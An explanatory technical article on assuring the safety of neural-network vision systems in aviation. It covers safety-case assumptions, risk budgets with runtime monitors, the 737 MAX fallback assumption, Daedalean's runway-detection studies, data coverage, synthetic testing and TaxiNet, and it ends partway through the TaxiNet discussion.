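Contracts work well between components, but a safety case has to persuade people. Engineers often draw its reasoning as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. Arrows lead from a claim to the smaller claims that support it, and from those to circles that refer to evidence, such as a test report.

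The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lets writers attach context and assumptions to a claim. Context defines or limits the claim's scope, while an assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Both also apply to the whole argument supporting the claim, so writers need not repeat them.

For the runway function, the top claim might be that the guidance is acceptably safe on approach, with the written domain as its context. A supporting claim might be that the network locates the runway accurately inside that domain, with test results as evidence. One assumption might be that the stored runway coordinates are correct.

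Under the standard's definition, an engineer who draws "the threshold stripes are legible" as an assumption is recording that this argument offers no support for it. If safety depends on the stripes being legible, someone has to turn the statement into a claim with its own evidence, such as inspection records, or show where another argument supports it.

Graydon criticised the context element because its definitions allow several interpretations, and warned that readers who interpret it differently might have misplaced confidence in the system's safety. An operational design domain is easy to misread in this way. One reader may take it to mean only that the function is safe whenever the listed conditions hold ($A \Rightarrow G$). Another may take it to mean that the aircraft will use the function only in those conditions. Both see the same diagram, but the first still expects an argument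 that $A$ holds, while the second thinks the diagram already includes one.

### What can be done about each assumption

The assumptions behind runway detection, like the parameters of an operational design domain, can concern operations, the environment or the system. System assumptions cover the equipment, as well as the people and components that act on the detection output.

Every assumption must be a statement that could be false. Li and colleagues left statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because nobody could say what would violate them. "The weather is suitable" has the same problem, which a specific condition such as "visibility is at least 4 km" avoids.

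Developers can validate an assumption before the flight, enforce it through a procedure or the design, monitor it in flight, or accept the risk that it fails. The table gives examples for a runway detector.

| Assumption | Kind | Treatment | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is within 4° of the centreline | Operational | Monitored: the aircraft compares its satellite position with the runway's coordinates | Jamming disturbs the satellite position |
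| Only one runway is a candidate | Operational | Enforced by design: the function will not engage at other airports | The airport database is out of date |
| Visibility is at least 4 km | Environmental | Enforced by procedure: the crew check the weather report first | Haze thickens after the report |
| The threshold stripes are legible | Environmental | Validated: someone inspects the runway | Tyre rubber covers the paint after the inspection |
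| The camera points in the recorded direction | System | Validated: a technician measures it after installation | A hard landing moves the camera |
| No insect blocks the lens in the last few seconds | System | Accepted as residual risk | It happens more often than the developers estimated |

Validation suits facts that change slowly, and the developers must decide how long each result remains valid. Enforcement reduces the function's availability by restricting when the aircraft may use it. It is also only as reliable as the crew or database it depends on. Monitoring suits conditions that can change during the approach, provided the aircraft can measure them without relying on the network.

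To justify accepting a risk, developers need a numerical estimate of it that they can defend. For example, if an insect blocked the lens at a critical moment once in a million approaches, and one in a hundred of those events led to a hazard, accepting the risk would add 10⁻⁸ to the probability of a hazard on each approach.

Important assumptions usually have more than one safeguard. An operator could combine a yearly inspection of the stripes with a rule against using the function during resurfacing, and the monitor could also check the image.

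### A risk budget for one approach

Developers can account for the assumptions and the guarantee in a single sum of failure probabilities. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) allow the learned function a certain probability of failure over its whole domain. Their notional analysis of a vision-based landing system classes missing the runway as a major failure and permits it with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Conventional software monitors and limits the network's output. The 10⁻⁴ figure is an average over the domain, so a full budget also has to cover approaches on which the aircraft leaves the domain.

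On any approach, the aircraft either stays inside the domain or leaves it, and the runtime monitor either raises an alarm in time or does not. This gives four cases that never overlap and together cover every approach. The probability of a hazardous outcome is therefore the sum of four terms:

$$P = (1-q)(1-a)\,h_{in} \;+\; q\,m\,h_{miss} \;+\; q\,(1-m)\,h_{fb} \;+\; (1-q)\,a\,h_{fb}$$

The symbols have these meanings, with numbers chosen purely for illustration:

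- $q$ is the probability of a domain exit during the approach, 10⁻³.
- $m$ is the probability that the monitor misses an exit, 10⁻².
- $a$ is the probability of a false alarm while the aircraft is inside the domain, 10⁻².
- $h_{in}$ is the probability of a hazard inside the domain without an alarm, 10⁻⁷.
- $h_{miss}$ is the probability of a hazard after a missed exit, 0.1.
- $h_{fb}$ is the probability of a hazard during the fallback, 10⁻⁵.

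| Case | Calculation | Probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, no alarm, hazard | 0.999 × 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8% |
| Domain exit missed, hazard | 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 83% |
| Domain exit caught, fallback fails | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| False alarm inside the domain, fallback fails | 0.999 × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8% |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

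For an aeroplane that flies two hours per landing, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, this is within the FAA's limit for a major failure condition (10⁻⁵) but above its limit for a hazardous one (10⁻⁷).

Missed exits account for most of the total, although they happen on only one approach in 100,000. Making the network ten times safer inside the domain would reduce the total by only 7%, while a tenfold reduction in $q$, $m$ or $h_{miss}$ would reduce it by about three-quarters. Developers can make exits rarer by adding a margin to a procedure, such as requiring a reported visibility of 6 km when the domain needs 4 km. They can make missed exits less dangerous by training the network beyond its domain, as in the LARD 2.0 experiment.

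The remaining option is a better monitor, since making the existing one more sensitive may not improve safety. Suppose that a stricter alarm threshold cuts the miss rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ but raises the false-alarm rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. The missed-exit term falls to 10⁻⁷, the false-alarm term rises to 10⁻⁶, and the total stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, while one approach in ten now ends in an unnecessary fallback. With these numbers, cutting the miss rate by one percentage point lowers the total only if it raises the false-alarm rate by less than ten percentage points.

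The sum is exact if each probability is correct for its case, but developers may be tempted to measure each factor separately. If the monitor and the network use the same image, the exits that the monitor misses may be the ones that mislead the network most. In the worst case, every missed exit is hazardous, so $h_{miss}$ is 1 instead of 0.1 and the total rises to about 10⁻⁵.

The fallback may also work less well after a real exit than after a false alarm. Haze that takes the aircraft out of the domain also makes it harder for the pilot to see the runway and take over. If the fallback failed one time in a thousand in those conditions, caught exits would add as much risk as missed ones. Developers should therefore estimate the fallback's reliability in the conditions that trigger it.

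### A fallback that depended on pilots: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about a fallback, and the assumption proved wrong. The aircraft's new Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no learned parts. If either of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

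Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in normal flight. The classification depended on how pilots would respond. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised, all without exceptional skill or strength. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. The classification mattered because a major failure condition is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

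Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the engineers simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In a real aircraft, the same sensor fault also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, none of which the simulator pilots faced.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a sensor fault repeatedly activated MCAS, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after a similar fault, killing 157. The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. These findings were preliminary, and the NTSB stressed when it released the report that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, which it left to the authorities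 investigating the accidents.

In terms of the risk budget, Boeing had estimated $h_{fb}$ under easier conditions than pilots would face when they needed the fallback. The fault that created the hazard also distracted the pilots who had to deal with it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. A runway detector that hands control back to the pilot at 300 feet, possibly with several alerts sounding, depends on the same kind of assumption.

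### Premises and assumptions in an argument for a neural network

An FAA-sponsored study led by GE has tried to build a complete safety argument for neural networks in aircraft. It uses the Overarching Properties, three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for products that existing standards do not suit:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely capture the behaviour that the stakeholders want.
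- Correctness: the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, applied the properties to networks that estimate the charge and health of a flight recorder's backup battery, a level D function. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), they consider a much harder case, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assume level A because steering the wrong way could be catastrophic. Their work is research, not FAA policy.

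The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the runway. A filter in front of each network is meant to block any input unlike the training data. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

Results from a small published network trained on simulated images of a single runway show how much a guarantee can depend on one assumption, in this case about the time of day. A version trained only on morning images had an average squared error of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 on night images. A version trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images had errors of 3.2 in the morning and 15.7 at night.

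The argument for each property depends on premises, and each premise needs its own evidence. For Intent, one premise is that the requirements cover every constraint the stakeholders have set, and another is that the development data contain no malicious examples. One premise for Correctness is that the data used for the final checks represent the foreseeable operating conditions. The two premises for Innocuity are that the safety assessment has identified every failure condition of the learned component that could have an unacceptable impact, and that requirements mitigate all of them.

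The level A case forced the team to revise the second of these Innocuity premises. A network can give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not seen before, and nothing inside the component can detect the error. Paul and colleagues therefore allow a requirement on the downstream system to provide the mitigation. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They offer this only as a simple illustration, but if the three networks share training data and low sun skews all their estimates in the same direction, the estimates will agree and the system will not announce a failure.

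The safety argument keeps assumptions separate from premises. The team assumes that the upstream component prepares images identically during development, final checks and flight, and that the downstream system meets the requirements placed on it. The argument for the network includes no evidence for either assumption, so engineers must verify both separately, using existing standards such as DO-178C or the Overarching Properties. As in a contract, one component's assumptions become another's guarantees. This works only if someone checks that every assumption has a person or team responsible for it.

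Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they may be unable to support some of their premises. In 2023 they wrote that it may be impossible to guarantee that the final test data represent the operating conditions when those conditions vary continuously, as distance, angle and light do. In 2026 they added that it is hard to prove that an assessment has found every failure condition of a system operating in the real world.

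They also leave open how to define an abnormal input for something as complex as an image, which engineers need to do to design the filter. Without such a definition, nobody can measure how many domain exits the filter misses. Another open question is how to assign a failure probability to a neural network, as engineers do for a conventional sensor. The risk budget requires that probability for flight inside the domain.

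## What evidence shows that the function works throughout its domain?

Developers can estimate how often a runway detector fails inside its domain by running it on approaches not used in its training. This gives a failure rate for the mix of conditions in the test. To extend that rate to the whole domain, they have to consider how many approaches they tested, how independent those approaches were and which conditions were missing.

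### How many successful approaches are enough?

Suppose that the function fails on each approach with probability $p$, and that the approaches are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ approaches is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent approaches without a failure. A thousand such approaches give a bound of about 0.3%, and a bound of 10⁻⁵ needs about 300,000. A single failure during the test raises the required number to about 470,000.

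Few developers could fly 300,000 approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues report that Daedalean's crews recorded about 40 approaches in three two-hour flights in Florida. At that pace, 300,000 would take 45,000 flight hours, or about five years of non-stop flying for one aircraft. Designers can accept a higher failure rate from the network if conventional software checks its output. In the previous section's notional landing system, the network may miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches, and 30,000 failure-free approaches would be enough to show that it meets this limit.

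The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a network fails on one in every 1,000 approaches into low sun and never fails otherwise. If low sun accounts for 0.1% of the test, 300,000 approaches include about 300 into low sun, and the network has a 74% chance of failing on none of them. If it does, the developers would report a failure rate below 10⁻⁵. An operator that lands into low sun on one approach in five would have a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the bound.

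Developers can guard against this by testing each condition separately and adding up the results:

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the failure rate in condition $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of approaches flown in it. Each operator can insert its own shares. But each condition must be tested separately, so showing the same bound for ten conditions takes ten times as many approaches.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

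Daedalean's camera takes six images a second, so a 90-second approach produces 540 images. If each image counted as a test, the 300,000 tests would take only about 560 approaches, but consecutive images show almost the same scene, and whatever causes an error in one is usually still there in the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the network's errors persist by calculating the integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly how far apart in time two images must be for their errors to count as unrelated. Averaged over the training approaches, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the output. On that basis, the 540 images from one approach provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

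Even 30 is too high, because the calculation first subtracts the average error of each approach. An error that stays constant throughout an approach, such as one caused by a dirty lens, therefore doesn't affect the result. For failures with causes like this, each approach counts as one test at most. Ten approaches to the same runway on the same afternoon may count as fewer than ten tests, since they share the same weather, light and runway paint.

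Treating images as independent can also make the rest of the system look safer than it is. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability that the tracking software would lose a runway within five minutes if the detector missed it in 10% of images. The probability is 1.6% if the software drops the runway after five consecutive misses, but 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it drops it after ten. They assumed independent misses for simplicity, and said that a complete assessment would include correlations. If a patch of haze hides the runway for two seconds, the detector misses it twelve times in a row, so the probability of losing the runway is at least the probability of meeting such a patch.

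### How much of the domain do the data cover?

A test could include 300,000 independent approaches, all in fine weather. EASA therefore expects the test data to cover the whole domain. The simplest check is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, called bins, and count how many combinations of bins contain data.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five bins each make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells. The 200,000 real images that Daedalean collected could fill at most about 2% of them. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in every cell would take 300 independent failure-free tests per cell, or about 2.9 billion in total.

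Balduzzi and colleagues applied this check to three position parameters with ten bins each, and found data in about 700 of the 1,000 cells. With one bin per parameter the coverage would have been 100%, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the bin sizes. They plotted other parameters two at a time, such as weather against season. Checking pairs takes much less work, because ten parameters with five bins each have only 1,125 two-way combinations. But it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wet runway, low sun and an aircraft well to the left of the centreline.

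Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try to make the full check manageable by removing cells that cannot occur or do not matter. Their method, from DLR, has five steps:

1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, after checking that this hides no difference that matters for safety.
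2. Work out which parameters depend on one another, and whether the dependence follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Use those dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. List the cells that contain no data, create new scenarios to fill them, and repeat until none is empty.

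The method was tested on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that doesn't use a camera. Its domain has five variables, each divided into bins: the difference in altitude between two aircraft (100 bins), the climb rate of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins), and the system's previous advice (9 bins). Together these make 55,296,000 cells. The team skipped the method's first step because there were so few variables. It then used a single bin each for the other aircraft's climb rate and the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

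Physics removed some of the rest. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and the other aircraft flies level in all the scenarios. With $\tau$ seconds left, a near-collision (less than 100 feet of vertical separation) is possible only if the difference in altitude, in feet, is at most

$$h_{max}(\tau) = \min\Big(1500,\; 100 + \frac{3200}{60}\,\tau\Big)$$

With 10 seconds left, for example, the limit is about 630 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, 60% fewer than before.

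The team then checked 1.97 million states from its earlier simulations against these cells. The states filled only 2,001 cells, or 2.6%. Before the reduction, they had filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, so the method discarded more than two-thirds of the cells with data. The team had not designed those simulations for coverage, and Stefani and colleagues think the most valuable part of the result is the list of 74,415 cells still to test.

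Most of the reduction came from giving two variables a single bin each, not from physics. This cut the number of cells by a factor of 288, so a coverage claim based on the remaining cells has to assume that the other aircraft flies level. Removing diverging encounters is also questionable, because the system exists to change how the aircraft moves. Bad advice to climb could turn a harmless encounter into a dangerous one, and tests that leave out diverging encounters would miss this.

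Stefani and colleagues add that one data point is enough to mark a cell as covered. Full coverage would therefore show that every cell had been tested, but not that the system behaved correctly there. The method also needs parameters that can be put in order, which is a problem for a runway detector because terrain types such as forest, water and desert have no natural order.

### Daedalean's landing studies, 2019 to 2022

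Daedalean's work with EASA and the FAA was an early public attempt to assemble all this evidence for a real vision system. The first project with EASA, from July 2019 to March 2020, used the landing system as its example and produced the W-shaped process. This process adapts the V-shaped diagram of conventional development, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. It adds steps for collecting data, training the model and verifying it on the developers' computers. Engineers then convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The last step is an independent check of whether the developers used the data properly.

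The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used Daedalean's traffic detector as its example. The updated edition of *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, concentrating on the move to aircraft hardware, methods for explaining a network's outputs, and how a network fits into a system's safety assessment. According to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021), findings from both projects fed into the guidance that EASA proposed in April 2021 for AI that assists people.

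The FAA project applied the W-shaped process to the landing system from September 2020 to September 2021. The agency published the report in May 2022, according to a press release carried by AVweb (2022). A detector network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. Another network, the runway extractor, processes a small crop around the runway and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's geometry in the image, with an uncertainty for each. The positioning software uses these numbers and smooths its results over time.

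Daedalean gathered its 200,000 images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and people annotated each one in about 20 seconds. The table compares the system's main operating limits with the gaps Balduzzi and colleagues found in the data.

| Condition | Stated limit | Scarce or missing in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | Close range with the camera pointing well to one side |
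| Vertical approach angle | 2.5° to 8° | Steep approaches far from the centreline |
| Angle from the centreline | Less than 5° | Large angles |
| Camera direction relative to the runway | Less than 30° | Large angles |
| Sun | More than 5° above the horizon | Sun higher than 70° |
| Weather | Daytime, visibility at least 4 km | Less favourable weather |
| Runway | Hard surface, clear markings, listed in the onboard database | Runways wider than 50 metres |
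| Surroundings | None stated | Desert |

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that a sun at 70° affects the camera in practically the same way as one at 90°, so they do not worry about the missing sun angles. They make no such argument for bad weather, and conclude that the data are not yet complete enough.

Daedalean's process requires a separate test set, but the company did not assemble one for the FAA project because the system was still in design. The team instead used its validation sets, which the developers had already consulted while choosing a model. The figures below, from one stage of training, show errors in the distance, measured in the image, from the threshold to the point where the runway's edges would meet if extended. The last column shows how often the error was within the one standard deviation that the extractor predicted, which should happen about 68% of the time.

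| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, chosen at random from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Other approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Other approaches at a Florida airfield | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Other approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
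| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was more than ten times as large on new runways as on random images from the training flights. Some of those random images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so they are a weak test of how well the model handles new images. The extractor's uncertainty estimates were also far too small on new runways, so software that relies on them would give a bad measurement too much weight. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised some features of the training runways and needed further development.

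### The generalisation argument and its assumptions

For deep networks, guarantees for unseen images based on the network's complexity and the amount of training data are usually very weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one method that guarantees just over 5% accuracy on a standard image-recognition benchmark, where the network's measured accuracy is 65%. They use test results instead.

They divide each error by the standard deviation that the extractor predicted for it. If these normalised errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average over $n$ independent test images is close to the true average. With probability $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

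$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$, the inverse error function, converts the required confidence into a number of standard deviations. For a million images, $\sigma$ of at most 5 and $\delta$ of about 10⁻⁸, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03. The average error would therefore be known to within 3% of a predicted standard deviation.

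The result depends on four assumptions, and the project's own data cast doubt on most of them:

- The errors follow a normal distribution. This fitted well for typical errors but less well for the largest ones.
- The standard deviation is below 5. This looks safe, since the observed values were all below 1.
- The developers have a million independent images. The real validation sets held about 2,000 each, and the team assumed "for the sake of the example" that a million images would give the same averages. A million images would come from 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, or about 1,840 approaches. If each approach counts as one test, $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.03 to about 0.7.
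- The images represent the conditions in service. The team left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were biased, probably for lack of training data.

The bound also concerns average error, while safety depends on how often the network makes large errors. Calculating that frequency from the average and standard deviation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which fits large errors worst. At best, the calculation shows how such an argument would work once the data existed.

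Balduzzi and colleagues also checked whether the extractor was using the right parts of the image. They blurred one small square at a time and measured how much the estimated position changed. The runway's edges and corners and the horizon mattered most, although at Buochs the surroundings became more important close to the runway. This test can expose a network that relies on something irrelevant, but the team points out that it gives no certainty about images outside the data.

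### What the flight tests added

The Florida demonstration consisted of two flights in a Cessna 182, with 18 approaches according to the report's summary and 20 plotted in its appendix. On the first approach, to a runway in the training data, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the way. GPS was the only reference, and the team assumed it was accurate to about 10 metres.

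At Vero Beach, which was not in the training data, the system worked on two of the first four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, the uncertainty estimates became very high, and the system gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

The second flight took place around sunset. The system worked on Vero Beach's other runway despite severe glare, but it slightly underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the onboard database was wrong. A narrow runway nearby can look the same to a single camera as a wide one further away, so the software needs the true width to set the scale. A width that is 5% too small makes every distance 5% too short, however accurately the network marks the runway. On the final landing, in light well below the operating limits, the system did not detect the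 runway at all. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it.

Eighteen perfect approaches would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 15%. The flights were more useful for revealing kinds of failure that engineers can now design for, including those caused by parallel runways, a river that looks like a runway and a wrong number in a database. The tests provided no evidence about the subsystem that screens out unfamiliar images, because it was unfinished and the aircraft flew without it.

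Avidyne, an American avionics company, combined Daedalean's traffic detector with its own hardware in a product called PilotEye and applied for FAA approval in December 2021. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* gives the planned assurance level as C and describes PilotEye as a candidate to be the first certified cockpit application with a machine-learned component. The FAA has continued its own research with other partners, including the GE-led work on runway alignment by Paul and colleagues.

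### What MLEAP found about the available methods

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which methods could support such evidence. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and reported in May 2024. Their three examples were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and avoiding collisions between drones. None involved a camera in flight, so the results apply only indirectly to runway detection.

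In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues distinguish the completeness of data from its representativeness. Roughly, data is complete if it covers every part of the domain and representative if it occurs in realistic proportions. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties and tested a selection of methods for assessing both. None of the methods could isolate even a few of the factors, and all gave imprecise information that experts had to interpret. The tests on speech data produced nothing useful.

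The team recommends planning data collection from the domain, then using the trained model's errors to find where the data are too sparse. This is sensible, but it gives developers no number to show a regulator as proof of completeness.

Galibert and colleagues found that mathematical bounds on generalisation can be precise for networks of moderate size but that results for deep networks were inconclusive, which is consistent with Daedalean's decision to rely on test results. They also warn that an accuracy figure such as 95% is of little use until engineers know how the errors are distributed. A runway detector that fails on a random 5% of images is much easier to tolerate than one that fails on every image of a particular runway.

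A robust network keeps performing well when its input changes. Formal methods can prove robustness mathematically, for example by showing that changing any or all pixels by up to two brightness levels will never move the predicted position of a runway corner by more than 3 pixels. Galibert and colleagues found that most such proofs are local, meaning that they cover only inputs very similar to one particular photograph. Haze also changes an image by much more than two brightness levels, and it alters the whole image in a coordinated way. Statistical tests can include haze but only sample the possibilities, so the team recommends combining them with formal proofs.

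### When do results from synthetic images count?

Synthetic images could help fill the gaps. Daedalean generated 30,000 of them from three-dimensional models of real places. Its developers could choose the position, sun angle and weather in each image, and the computer produced exact annotations. Such images can show a steep approach far from the centreline without anyone having to fly it.

Using them for training needs no strong assumption, because a test on real images will reveal whether they helped. Using them as test evidence is different. For each condition $c$ that developers test only in simulation, they have to assume that

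$$E_{real}(c) \le E_{sim}(c) + \Delta$$

where $E_{real}$ and $E_{sim}$ are the error rates on real and synthetic images, and $\Delta$ is an allowance for the difference. Developers can measure this difference only where they have both kinds of image, but they need it where they have only synthetic ones. The argument therefore depends on extrapolating from one set of conditions to another.

Daedalean's figures show that the allowance can be large. The median error on synthetic images was half that on random real images from the training flights, and less than a twentieth of that on new runways. Part of the gap has harmless explanations. People make small mistakes when they annotate real images, which adds to the measured error, and the synthetic validation images came from the same collection as the synthetic training images, so they did not test new places. Still, the synthetic result would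 have been a very poor prediction of the error on a new runway.

The extrapolation is fairly plausible for the aircraft's position, because the projection from runway to image follows exact equations and engineers can check the simulated camera against the real one. It is less plausible for weather and light, where the result depends on how faithfully the software renders haze, glare and wet asphalt. LARD is restricted to clear daylight because of a limit of this kind.

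To test the extrapolation directly, developers can fly a set of approaches, recreate each one in the simulator with the same positions and sunlight, and check whether the network performs poorly on the same approaches in both. Matching the average error is not enough, because a simulator could do that without ever producing the glare that causes the worst failures. Developers can then estimate $\Delta$ from some conditions, such as midday and overcast approaches, use it to predict the error rate in low sun, and fly enough low-sun approaches to check that prediction.

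Balduzzi and colleagues also ran simulations without images. They drew random errors from the distribution they had estimated for the network, fed them into the positioning software, and compared the resulting position with the true one. In 20 illustrative runs each of a straight and a curved approach, the smoothing software removed most of the noise. Thousands more runs would take very little computation. But the method relies on every assumption behind the error distribution, and it treated errors in successive images as independent. Averaging twelve independent errors over two seconds makes the typical error about 3.5 times smaller, whereas averaging barely reduces errors that last three seconds. A realistic simulation would have to draw errors that persist as long as the measured ones did.

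## Can the assumptions be derived from the aircraft's safety requirement?

Test results show how often a network makes mistakes, but not how large a mistake the aircraft can tolerate. A contract that guarantees the network will locate runway corners within 3 pixels is useful only if that accuracy keeps the aircraft safe. To check this, engineers can start from the aircraft's safety requirement and work back to what the network has to get right. Several research teams have tried this on the same neural network, TaxiNet, so their methods are easy to compare.

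Boeing developed TaxiNet as an experiment in steering an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, and the network estimates two numbers from each image. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller converts these estimates into a steering command. The cycle repeats as the aircraft moves, so a mistake changes both where the aircraft goes and which images the network receives next.

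Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some researchers have instead used two looser limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because the edge of the taxiway is at that distance, and its heading must stay within 35° of the centreline, because beyond that it would be hard to manoeuvre.

### Searching simulated conditions for failures

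The most direct approach is to simulate the whole system in many conditions and see when it breaks the requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) did this on a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. The study varied six parameters: the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its initial heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, it had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

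TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. The team then reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. The network had therefore caused all the failures.

Plotting the results against each parameter revealed several causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in dim early-morning light. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crossed and hid the markings. The effect of cloud was harder to explain, because dark cloud made tracking much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The team noticed that in clear weather the aircraft's shadow moved across the image during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

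The team then retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original one.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The extra images helped at the crossing but made tracking worse on the rest of the runway. Even at the crossing, the aircraft still typically strayed several metres. In another experiment, the team kept the randomly chosen set, added images of the crossing and continued training, and success fell from 82% to 73%.

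A search like this produces conditions on the world that developers can write into an operational design domain, such as "no crossing runway" or "the aircraft's shadow is out of view". Whether the shadow is in view depends on the time of day and cloud cover together, so a domain that limits each separately would have to exclude every afternoon or every clear sky.

But the search covers only six parameters on one simulated runway, and it cannot show that no failures remain. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

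### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A proof of safety has to cover every image the camera could deliver, and nobody can list those images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained another neural network to produce them. It takes the cross-track error, the heading error and two numbers for everything else that changes the picture, such as where the centreline dashes fall, and produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the format that a small version of TaxiNet uses. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway.

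Katz and colleagues joined the generator to TaxiNet. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing verification software. The controller sets the steering angle $\phi$ from the network's estimates of the cross-track error $p$ (in metres) and the heading error $\theta$ (in degrees):

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

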